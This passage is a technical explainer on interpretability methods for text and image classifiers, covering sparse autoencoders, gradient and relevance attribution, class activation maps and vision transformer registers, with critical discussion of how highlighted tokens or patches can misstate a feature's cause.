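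This link is exact, but the n-gram with the highest score may not be important. Max-pooling picks a highest score even if nothing in the text is close to what the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues call n-grams picked in this way accidental. To find them, they gave each filter a threshold, chosen so that at least 75% of the values above it came from texts that the network had assigned to the class the filter supports. They then set every value below its threshold to zero. On a set of film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values and slightly improved the network's performance. A tool that highlights every n-gram picked by max-pooling would therefore mark many that the classifier doesn't need.

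One filter may also detect several kinds of phrase. "Still working perfect" and "still holding strong" both scored highly on the same filter, but "perfect" contributed most of the first phrase's score and "holding" most of the second's. Although it's easy to identify the phrase that set the filter's value in a particular review, it's harder to say what the filter detects in general.

Software can also trace a class score back to the words by following the contributions of all the filters at once. Winkler and Vogelsang (2017) did this in *What Does My Classifier Learn?* and coloured each word according to the class it supported most. To check the result, they chose the words they thought should matter in each test example and compared these with the highlighted words. The two sets matched completely for 57% of sentences from German car specifications, 59% of short questions and 32% of film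 reviews. A mismatch could mean that the tracing had failed or that the classifier relied on words a person would ignore.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a coloured snippet

The tracing is simple because each filter covers only a few words and the network has only one layer of filters. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has many layers, and each one changes the vector for every token. A single activation in these vectors often responds to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the likely reason: a language model represents more features than its vectors can hold separately, so the features overlap.

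A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that takes the vector of activations for one token, rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every value is zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the long list is a latent. In symbols,

z = S(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Here a is the token's activation vector, z is the list of latent values and â is the rebuilt copy. The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make â as close to a as possible. S is the sparsity rule. One common rule keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

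Suppose the activation vector has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the SAE has four latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Each latent has a direction, and the encoder multiplies the vector by that direction, number by number, and adds up the results. For simplicity, the constants are zero and the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder.

| Latent | Direction | Before the rule | After the rule |
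|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |

Only C stays active. The decoder multiplies C's direction by 2.2 and gets (1.76, 1.32), which is close to (2, 1). The difference is the reconstruction error. No latent represents it, so we can't explain it by looking at the latents, even though the original network used the full vector.

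For SAEfarer, Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE on a BERT model that classifies news articles. The SAE turns each token's 768 activations into 6,144 latents, eight of which can be active at a time. To identify what activates a latent, the software runs a collection of articles through both networks and stores the latent's value at every token. SAEfarer's underlined snippets come from the articles with the highest values.

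One latent activates most strongly on the word "shuttle" in all of its snippets, in phrases such as "to launch the space shuttle". Other latents activate on text about Nintendo's game consoles, on text about hostages, or on the first number in a sports score.

### From a latent to the classifier's mistakes

Eight latents are active per token, so a 50-token article could activate up to 400 different latents. The snippets for all 6,144 latents are too many for a person to read, so SAEfarer ranks the latents by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors.

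SAEfarer ranks latents using a confusion matrix, a table that counts the articles with each combination of true and predicted label. It computes a separate matrix for each latent, using only the articles in which at least one token activates that latent. The user then chooses a combination, and each latent's score is the percentage of its articles that have it. To investigate why the classifier mistakes technology articles for business ones, a user would set the predicted label to business and the true label to science or technology. If a latent is active in 200 articles and the classifier makes that mistake on 30 of them, the latent scores 15%. Setting the predicted label to "any" and the true label to "different" ranks the latents by the classifier's overall error rate on the articles that activate them.

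The user can open a latent from the ranked table and read its snippets, each shown beside the article's predicted and true labels. The user can thus go from a type of error to some of the words that tend to accompany it, much as a Rivelo user can go from a word in a removal set to the misclassified reviews. But Rivelo had already tested its words by removing them, and SAEfarer's ranking includes no such test.

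The percentages can also be misleading. A latent that is active in only two articles, both misclassified, would score 100%. The table shows how often each latent activates, which helps users notice such cases. An article also counts equally whether the latent is strongly active or barely above zero, although Kerrigan and colleagues point out that weak activations tend to be noisier.

Five PhD students tried the tool. All were researching the interpretability of machine learning and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier, then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten items. Their scores were 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100. The mean of 79 corresponds to "Good" on the scale's list of adjectives, so these five experts found the tool fairly easy to use. They had no second tool to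 compare it with, and the score doesn't measure whether their conclusions about the classifier were correct.

The students wanted to see whole articles, both for context and because a snippet couldn't show whether the classifier or the label somebody had given the article was wrong. Some latents had high error rates even though their snippets seemed to fit the predicted label. Most of the students also wanted to start from a text and see every latent that activates on it, as one would when investigating a single mistake.

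Some of the students doubted the SAE itself. Some latents had no clear pattern, and others were hard to activate with test sentences the students wrote. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that better training would help with the first problem. The second may have another cause, since a latent's value at a token depends on more than that token.

### Why the coloured token may not be the cause

BERT and most other current language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several units called attention heads. To update the vector for "shuttle", a head scores each token it can use, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the vector, weighted by their scores. After a few layers, the vector for "shuttle" contains information about much of the sentence.

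A latent might have a value of 3.0 on "shuttle" in "The space shuttle landed safely", but only 0.5 once "space" is removed. A tool like SAEfarer would draw its strongest line under "shuttle" and might leave "space" unmarked, although five-sixths of the value depended on "space". A reader who takes the line to show the cause will describe the latent as a detector for the word "shuttle", and will be puzzled when it hardly responds to an airport shuttle.

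The same thing can happen to a copied snippet. If the snippet begins at "shuttle", the value in the test box is 0.5 instead of 3.0. Under SAEfarer's rule it could even be zero, because the latent drops off the list if eight others now have larger values. In BERT, the missing cause may also come after the token, because BERT attends to tokens in both directions. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2, use only earlier tokens as context.

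*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that was active at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". When its value was divided among the tokens that attention had drawn on, "is" received 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" 0.11. The two pieces of "isn't", where a tool would have marked the text, received 0.00 and −0.01.

Breaking down the share from "is" showed that the model had used that position to get information about Dave, which an earlier layer had put there. The largest item in the breakdown was the reconstruction error, at 0.13, which was more than any latent contributed. Part of the explanation was therefore missing because the SAE hadn't captured it.

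Some token positions seem to collect more information than others. According to earlier research summarised in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the vector at a full stop carries a summary of the sentence before it, and information about a person or place gathers at the last token of the name. A latent that responds to complaints might therefore activate most strongly on the full stop at the end of one. A reader could learn much more from seeing the whole sentence than from seeing only the full stop highlighted.

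Researchers can also describe a feature without marking individual tokens. The SAE in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives each latent one value for a whole 128-token passage. To describe a latent, a language model is given several of these passages and told to summarise what they share, not to search for a trigger word. This avoids marking tokens in a misleading way, but the reader gets about a paragraph of text with no indication of which part mattered.

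### Testing words with and without their context

The most direct way to find the cause is to change the text and measure the latent again. For example, removing "space" lowers the value from 3.0 to 0.5. This test needs only a copy of the model and the SAE. However, deleting a word moves the later words forward and may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the word with a neutral placeholder keeps the positions but adds something the author didn't write.

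Removing one word at a time can also miss a cause when another word has the same effect. If the article contains both "NASA" and "space", and either is enough to activate the latent, removing just one changes nothing, as with "great" and "friendly" in the Rivelo example.

In a more drastic test, reported in *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 one token at a time, preceded only by the marker for the start of a text. In a published SAE for the model's eighth layer, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token on its own. A list of single tokens therefore describes at least part of what these latents respond to. The other 24% needed more than a single token, and a minority of the SAE's latents didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

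They also found that a token and the two before it are usually enough to produce nearly the same activation vector as the full text. This suggests that a short snippet will often work, though a small difference in the vector can still switch off a particular latent.

How often an underlined word is enough to explain a latent depends a good deal on the SAE's training, so the 76% is not a fixed property of language models. Dooms and Wilhelm trained other SAEs with an added lookup table that supplies a standard vector for each token, so the latents only had to represent what the context adds. Fewer than 5% of those latents activated on any single token.

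If no single token activates a latent, researchers can repeat the tests with chosen context added. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a latent that stayed at zero for every token in a scan of the vocabulary but activated when the tests included the word "Despite" as context. Scanning can also find words that a collection of examples misses. Another latent responded most strongly to "endforeach", a programming keyword that didn't appear in the examples on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. But a scan covers only the contexts that researchers choose to include, and the number of possible contexts is practically unlimited.

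The reverse experiment inserts words that strongly activate a latent into unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses it on latents that seem to represent reasoning, inserting three of the tokens that activate a latent most strongly into passages that contain no reasoning and measuring how much the latent's value rises. A clear rise means that the words can activate the latent without the reasoning. If the rise is negligible, the latent counts as context-dependent. Scattering words through a passage can break up phrases that belong together, which would make a latent for "space shuttle" look more dependent on context than it is. One version of the test reduces this problem by inserting each token together with the words that often come before it.

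### Sharing a latent's value among the words

Changing the text requires running the model again for every change. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives them for all the words. A word's gradient measures how fast the latent's value would change if the word's embedding changed slightly.

The shuttle latent shows what can go wrong. Let s stand for how much of "shuttle" is present, from 0 for a blank to 1 for the word as written, and let p do the same for "space". Suppose the latent's value is

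0.5s + 2.5sp

With both words present this is 3.0, and with "space" blanked out it is 0.5. Three ways of giving credit to the words produce the following scores:

| Method | "space" | "shuttle" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank out one word | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Gradient | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.0 |

The first two rows add up to more than the latent's value because they count the 2.5 that needs both words twice. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, fades both words in together from blank to full strength and averages the gradients along the way. The total is then correct, and the words share the 2.5 equally. But the equal split comes from the way the method fades the words in, and nothing in the network determines whether "space" should get 1.25 or 2.5. The methods measure slightly different things, so a reader needs to know which one produced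 the scores.

All gradient methods have trouble with inactive latents. If the sparsity rule has set a latent's value to zero, a small change to any word usually leaves it at zero, so every gradient is zero. Gradients can therefore help explain why a latent was active on one article, but not why it was inactive on a similar one.

An older alternative is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score to be explained and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if one input added 4 to a unit's total and another added −1, the total is 3. If the unit's relevance is 6, the first input receives 4/3 of that, or 8, and the second receives −1/3, or −2, so the amounts still add up to 6. At a max-pooling step, the n-gram with the highest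 value receives all the relevance. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*.

Arras and colleagues tested LRP on a CNN that sorts messages into 20 newsgroups. When they deleted words from each message in order of relevance to the correct group, highest first, the classifier's accuracy fell faster than when they chose the words by squared gradient. In messages that the classifier had got wrong, deleting the words with the lowest relevance raised the accuracy, which supports reading a negative score as evidence against the group. Squared gradients can't show such evidence because they are never negative, so part of LRP's advantage in this comparison comes from its scores having a sign. For example, the squared gradient gave "ride" a positive score even when the group being scored was not the one about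 motorcycles.

Arras and colleagues explained class scores, but the same procedure can start from a latent. If the latent's activation on "shuttle" is 3.0, the word scores should add up to roughly 3.0, apart from any amount assigned to the network's constant terms.

Applying LRP to transformers takes more work because it needs a rule for every operation in the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions had rules for attention but left out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing versions also ignored the information transformers receive about each token's position, so some of the score was lost on the way back. The paper adds rules that assign relevance to a token and its position together. This could matter a lot for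 a sentence like "Was Dr. Lee not great!", where word order changes the meaning.

### Following attention back

Another option is to examine only the route by which information reached the token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a formula for this using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to imitate one part of a layer instead of copying its activations. An earlier token's contribution through one attention head is the attention score multiplied by how well the information from that token matches the feature's encoder direction. If the attention score from "shuttle" to "space" is 0.5 and the match is 5.0, "space" contributes 2.5.

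Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built a tool called CircuitLens on this formula. It keeps the tokens where the feature is active and those that contributed unusually strongly through attention, and hides the rest of the text. For one feature, the active tokens had no clear pattern, but the contributing tokens were earlier mentions of the same thing or words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature apparently responded to references to something already mentioned, which someone looking only at the active tokens would probably have missed.

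The formula takes the attention scores as given, so it can show that "shuttle" received information from "space", but not why the head gave "space" a high score. It also assigns each share to a position, and the information at that position may have come from other words. In the sentence about Dave, "is" had the largest share, but some of the information it passed on had come from "Dave". Repeating the calculation layer by layer can trace the information further back, but the resulting diagram has many more branches.

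### From the prediction to the latents, and on to the words

So far, each calculation has explained why a latent was active. Someone checking a classifier usually wants to know about the latents that affected its prediction. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, combine the two questions. Their method first gives each latent a score for its importance to the prediction. It then multiplies that score by the gradient of the latent with respect to each input token, and adds up the results over all the latents:

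token's score = Σ (importance of latent × gradient of latent for that token)

Suppose the shuttle latent has an importance of 2 for the science label, and a second latent, which responds to transport, has an importance of −1. If their gradients for "space" are 2.5 and 1.0, the word's score is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1.0 = 4.0. The reader sees one strong highlight on "space" and can't tell that the two latents contributed with opposite signs. To explain a single latent, one can set its importance to 1 and all the others to 0, but the score is then just that latent's ordinary gradient, with all its limits.

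Mamalakis and colleagues applied the method to a ModernBERT classifier that reads text generated from patients' records and predicts whether they have Alzheimer's disease. The classifier was right for 72% of patients. They calculated scores with six attribution methods and trained another network to combine the scores into one explanation per patient. They judged the explanations mainly by their stability (how little they change when the input changes slightly) and by how much they concentrate on a few tokens.

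Going through the SAE made the combined explanations much more stable. One stability measure, where lower is better, fell from about 5.1 to 1.6 for patients with Alzheimer's and to 1.0 for the others. However, the explanations became less concentrated, and the scores of several ordinary gradient methods hardly changed.

Stability is a weak reason to trust a highlight, because a program that marked the same ten positions for every patient would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. The combining network was also trained using the same measures that Mamalakis and colleagues later used to judge it, so a good result on them is less surprising than it looks.

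They also gave the most important half of the tokens to ChatGPT and asked it to interpret them. Without the SAE, the selected tokens were often artefacts of the task, such as counts of instructions. With it, they reflected cognitive signs, such as slower processing speed, and demographic risk factors. Mamalakis and colleagues count this as an improvement, and doctors would find such highlights easier to accept. But a classifier can rely on artefacts, as the newsgroup classifier relied on email addresses. If this one does, the highlights made without the SAE are the accurate ones. Deleting the marked tokens and running the classifier again, as Arras and colleagues did, would help show which highlights are accurate. Mamalakis and colleagues leave evaluation with clinicians and patients to future work.

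### Reading the weights instead of the text

All of these methods require running text through the model. Liu and Deng instead multiply a latent's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the model's vocabulary, which gives each token a score for how strongly it should switch the latent on. A similar calculation with the decoder gives the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce next. For one latent in Google's Gemma 2, these included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

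The calculation is quick and doesn't depend on the choice of articles, but it assumes that the vectors at the latent's layer still resemble the original embeddings. In Meta's Llama 3.1, many latents in the first layers had a coherent list of input tokens, but after the first third of the layers almost none did, because attention and the other calculations had changed the vectors too much.

Gemma 2's latents had coherent lists of input tokens in the last layers as well as the first. The coherence in the last layers is hard to interpret because those lists may largely repeat the tokens that the latents promote. Gemma uses the same embeddings to read and produce tokens, and its latents have similar encoder and decoder directions.

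Liu and Deng checked the output lists by setting latents to zero and measuring how much the score of each latent's top token changed. Latents with a coherent list produced a larger change than comparable latents without one in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. They note that this is not the right test for the input lists. The output lists would need adapting for a classifier such as SAEfarer's, which scores four labels instead of predicting the next token.

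Golimblevskaia and colleagues test the input side directly with WeightLens, a second tool for transcoders. It takes candidate tokens from the weights, runs them through the model, and keeps only those that activate the feature. A token that works only in a certain context fails this check. For the invented latent, "shuttle" would probably pass, with its 0.5, but nothing would point to "space". WeightLens found confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of the features it examined in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Where it failed, descriptions based on the strongest activations also tended to be poor, so coloured snippets work worst for the features that most need an explanation from their context.

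## How is a feature linked to part of an image?

Software can underline a single word in a text and give the reader something to interpret, even when the real cause is elsewhere in the sentence, but in an image it has to mark whole areas because a single pixel means too little. A pixel is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue at one point, and a brown pixel could belong to an ox, a fence or a shadow. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 of them. If the photographer moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes, although the photo still shows the same ox. There are several ways to choose which areas to mark.

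### Cutting the picture into pieces

The areas can come from the image alone. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted LIME, their method that deletes words from texts, to images by grouping neighbouring pixels that look alike into irregular pieces called superpixels. LIME needs only the image and a classifier it can run. It turns random selections of superpixels grey and fits its weighted sum to the results, as it does for texts. The explanation shows the superpixels with the largest weights and hides the rest.

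Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a photo of a dog and an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME traced "electric guitar" to the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. The researchers also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. When it labelled a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This is better evidence for the method than the guitar photo, because the researchers knew in advance what the explanation should show.

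The outline of a LIME highlight comes from the program that divided the image into pieces, not from the classifier. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares several such programs because LIME can only assign importance to the pieces it receives. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), the pieces are poor when an image is noisy or something partly covers the object, so the paper proposes letting users draw their own. A hand-drawn piece is easier to interpret, but it also reflects what the user expected to matter.

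Some properties of an image don't belong to any one piece of it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". The colour covers the whole photo, so no superpixel explains the label. Greying out a superpixel can also affect the classifier in its own right. In a street scene, a grey patch could look like concrete, and the classifier's response to it then becomes part of the explanation.

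LIME also does not examine the classifier's own features. It shows that the fretboard mattered, but not whether the network responded to its parallel lines, colour or shape.

### What one cell of an activation map covers

Finding where a feature is active requires examining values inside the network. Image classifiers have long used convolutional neural networks, which work much like the text version, except that each filter moves both across and down the image. The outputs of one filter form a grid, called an activation map or channel. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, and the network gradually shrinks the maps, often to 7 by 7 cells in the last layer.

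Suppose one channel has its highest value in the middle cell of a 7 by 7 map. To show this on the photo, a tool enlarges the map to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell becomes a 32 by 32 square. A reader will naturally assume the network found something inside the middle square.

But the cell's value depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. One 3 by 3 filter covers 3 by 3 pixels. A second one applied to its output covers 5 by 5, because each of the cells it combines already covers 3 by 3. Shrinking the map makes the receptive field grow faster. For example, a simple network might apply two 3 by 3 filters in a row, then halve the map's width and height by combining each 2 by 2 block of cells into one. After five rounds of this, each cell of the final 7 by 7 map has a receptive field of 156 by 156 pixels.

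| | Width in pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Square drawn for the middle cell | 32 | 2% |
| Receptive field of the middle cell | 156 | 49% |

The feature may have responded to an ox's horns 50 pixels above the coloured square. But the receptive field is only an outer limit, and a cell may depend mostly on a small part of it.

Many tools smooth the enlarged map by interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. The smoothed map still contains only 49 measurements, although it looks as if it follows the outline of an object.

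### Adding up the channels for one class

The last layer usually has hundreds of channels, and the prediction depends on all of them. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that the channels' maps can be combined exactly if the network ends by averaging each channel over all positions (global average pooling) and then computing each class's score as a weighted sum of those averages.

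Let fₖ(p) be the value of channel k at position p, and wₖ the channel's weight for the class. The score is then

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p)

This leaves out the division by the number of positions, which only rescales the result. It also leaves out the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it made little difference. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the two sums can change places:

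S = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The inner sum now gives one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map, and they add up to the score. The method needs one image, one run of the network and the weights of its last layer.

For example, in a map of 2 by 2 cells, channel one has the value 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. Channel two has the value 8 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.25. All other values are zero.

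| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel one × 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel two × −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Class activation map | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The score is 0, the same as for an image that activates neither channel, but the map has evidence for the class in one corner and against it in another. A tool that drew only the positive values would show a bright patch at the top left and nothing else. Many tools also give each map's highest value the strongest colour, which makes a weak score look as convincing as a strong one.

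The order of averaging and weighting can be swapped only because no other steps follow the last activation maps. Several well-known networks had further layers there, so Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and retrained the networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting maps therefore apply to the altered networks, not the originals.

They tested the maps by using them to find objects. For each map, they kept the area above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around its largest connected part. The networks had been trained on image labels alone, without boxes. With five guesses per image, their best version failed to give both the right category and a good box for 37.1% of test images, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is. The 37.1% relied on extra rules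 for choosing boxes, and without them the error was 42.9%. A network with the same architecture, trained with boxes, had an error of 26.7%.

Finer maps seem to improve localisation. Zhou and colleagues' version of GoogLeNet had a 14 by 14 map and a localisation error of 43.0% on the validation images, compared with 49.3% for the original network, which had a 7 by 7 map. Their version was slightly worse at classification, however. The type of pooling had a smaller effect. When they kept only each channel's highest value instead of its average, as the text networks do, the classification error hardly changed but the localisation error rose to 45.3%. Their explanation is that a network can get a high maximum by responding to one distinctive part of an object, but has to respond to all of it to get a high average.

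However, a box test is a questionable way to judge an explanation. For the dog breed briard, the map marked mainly the head. If the network recognises briards by their heads, the map is right about the network, but a box around the head misses most of the dog. A map that marked the snow behind a wolf would also fail the test, although maps are most useful when they reveal that a network relies on the background.

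### Naming what a channel detects

A class activation map mixes all the channels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead compared single channels with things that people had already outlined in photos. Its image collection, Broden, combines several datasets in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. A program assigned the colour labels.

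The software runs every image through the network and collects all of a channel's values. It sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges the channel's map of values for each image to the size of the image, placing each value at the centre of its cell's receptive field, and marks the areas above the threshold. To compare the marks with a concept such as "lamp", the software totals the area that both cover across all the images and divides it by the total area that at least one of them covers. If a channel's marks cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 4,000, and 500 pixels belong to both, the result is 500/4,500, or about 0.11.

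Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if this figure is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If the marks and the lamps covered equal areas, a channel would pass with only 8% of its marked pixels on a lamp. They wanted to rank networks, and they found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking. Someone who wants to know what a particular channel does should look at the figure as well as the name.

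"Network Dissection" also tested whether single channels were worth naming. It replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserved all the information, so a suitably adjusted network could classify exactly as before, but the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. The original channels matched human concepts much better than random combinations did, though other, carefully chosen combinations might do better still.

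The software can only choose names from the list. It called one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit photos of crosswalks, and only images of other things, such as blinds or stairs, would show which is better. The method also measures only where a channel is active, not whether it affects the prediction.

### One feature's part in one prediction

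*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CRP, a method that connects the region, the feature and the prediction. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps one channel's share, sets the others to zero, and continues back to the pixels.

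Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 10, of which a fur channel receives 6, an eye channel 3 and the remaining channels 1. The ordinary method spreads all 10 over a single map. CRP can spread the 6 and the 3 over separate maps, each showing which pixels made that channel count towards "dog". The values in each map add up to the channel's share.

For a photo that a network had labelled as a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly marked the head. CRP separated two channels on the head, one for red spots and one for black eyes, from two channels for dots on the body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The researchers named the channels themselves after looking at other photos in which each channel was important.

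Achtibat and colleagues also choose those photos by how much the channel contributed to a prediction, whereas most tools show the images on which it has its highest activation. For a group of channels that responded to a watermark, the images with the highest activation suggested that the channels detected white strokes in general. The images with the highest contribution suggested that they detected strokes in written characters, which is what the network mostly used them for.

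Activation and relevance can differ sharply. In one network, four channels all responded to buttons and were active in similar places on the same photo, so they would have looked like duplicates to a reader who had only the activation maps. For a photo of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the correct label, and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a photo of a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed.

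The shares come from a rule for dividing up the score, so they need to be checked by experiment. Achtibat and colleagues took the 20 channels that contributed most around the watermark on a photo of a safe and set them to zero one after another. The network's confidence in "safe" changed, but it still classified the photo as a safe, so the watermark had helped but wasn't decisive. One of these channels was also useful for detecting a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so deleting it to remove the watermark's influence could damage other predictions.

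### Searching a network by description

Looking through example photos takes too long when a network has thousands of channels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to automate much of this. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors, so that the vectors for a photo and a fitting caption are close together.

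For each channel or other unit a user wants to inspect, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part with CRP, and converts the crops to CLIP vectors. The average of about 30 vectors represents the unit. The user can then type "palm tree", and the software ranks the units by how close they are to that text, after subtracting how close they are to an empty text. CRP also measures how much each unit contributed to a prediction.

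In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos with 1,000 categories, the units that contributed to "ox" included some for horns and fur, but also some for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The last three often appear in photos of working oxen. To test whether they affected the classification, Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained them but no ox. Including only one of the three had little effect, but with all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the images.

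A second test by Dreyer and colleagues shows the risk of reading too much into such a link. A network for detecting skin cancer relied partly on rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They found 40 of the 512 units in its second-to-last layer that matched these artefacts and removed those units. But when they added a red tint to photos of harmless spots, accuracy still fell by over 20%, so information about the colour must have reached the prediction through other units too. Retraining the network on photos with artefacts pasted in at random worked much better.

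A single average can also misrepresent a unit that responds to more than one thing. If half the crops show oxen and half show ploughs, the average lies between the two and may match neither. To spot such units, Dreyer and colleagues split each unit's crops into two groups and score how far apart the groups' averages are.

SemanticLens also works on newer types of network, but Dreyer and colleagues had no version of CRP for vision transformers. For these, the software crops images using enlarged activation maps, which may point to the wrong part of the image.

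### Patches that carry information about the whole picture

A vision transformer first cuts the image into equal square patches. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of P by P pixels (*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, 2026), so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, and self-attention then passes information between these vectors, as it does between tokens in a language model. To make a prediction, the network either averages the patch vectors or uses an extra vector, called the [CLS] token, that collects information from the patches.

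The vectors stay in a 14 by 14 grid, so a tool can still map where a feature is active. But after one layer of attention, any patch's vector may contain information from any other patch. The receptive field is then the whole image, so it no longer narrows down which part of the image activated the feature.

Some patch vectors even lose most of the information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2% of the patch vectors in DINOv2, a large vision transformer from Meta, were roughly ten times as long as the rest. The patches they came from looked very similar to their neighbours and were often in a plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the long ones contained.

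| What the linear model had to do | Ordinary patch | Long-vector patch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Rebuild the patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Name the type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Name the model of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network recognises patches with little useful content and reuses them to store information about the whole image. A patch of empty sky could therefore be a far better guide to the type of aircraft than most other patches. If a feature for a certain aircraft were active in that patch, an activation map would mark the sky.

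One solution is to add a few empty tokens, called registers, where the network can store this information, and to discard them at the end. In the networks trained with registers, the long vectors disappeared. With DINOv2, the score of a program that finds objects from the patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photos, but with another network, OpenCLIP, it fell slightly.

Registers make the maps cleaner, but ordinary patches still exchange information. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) also points out that the [CLS] token can now take information from the registers instead of the patches, which could make it harder to trace a prediction back to a place in the image. The network has to learn to use registers in training, so they don't help someone who needs to inspect an existing network that lacks them.

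### Are the marked patches the cause?

Researchers have recently applied sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, usually training the autoencoders on the vectors of individual patches. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the resulting latents as hypotheses that need testing by controlled changes. Researchers still usually describe a latent by collecting the images on which it is most active and marking the patches with the highest values.

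Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested whether those patches are the cause. They trained an SAE for each layer of a CLIP image network. One latent, which they named "Despair", had its highest value on a patch of floor in the background of a photo. They used a version of relevance propagation for transformers to trace this value back to some spilled pills elsewhere in the photo. According to Han and colleagues, the latent activates only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

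One test of such results, across many latents and images, started with a blank image and added the original's patches one at a time. If the order is right, the latent's value should recover after only a few patches. At every layer tested, ordering patches by attribution worked better than ordering them by activation. The advantage was modest for latents that activated where one would expect.

This is direct evidence that the brightest patches are often not the ones a latent depends on most, but it is less informative about why. A nearly blank image with three patches of a photo is unlike anything in the training data, so the latent might respond to it unusually. Han and colleagues also don't report removing just the pills or just the face from the original image, the obvious test of their account of "Despair". The patch of floor may be one of Darcet and colleagues' storage places, since they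 found long vectors in OpenCLIP networks of this size, but Han and colleagues didn't measure the length of the patch's vector.

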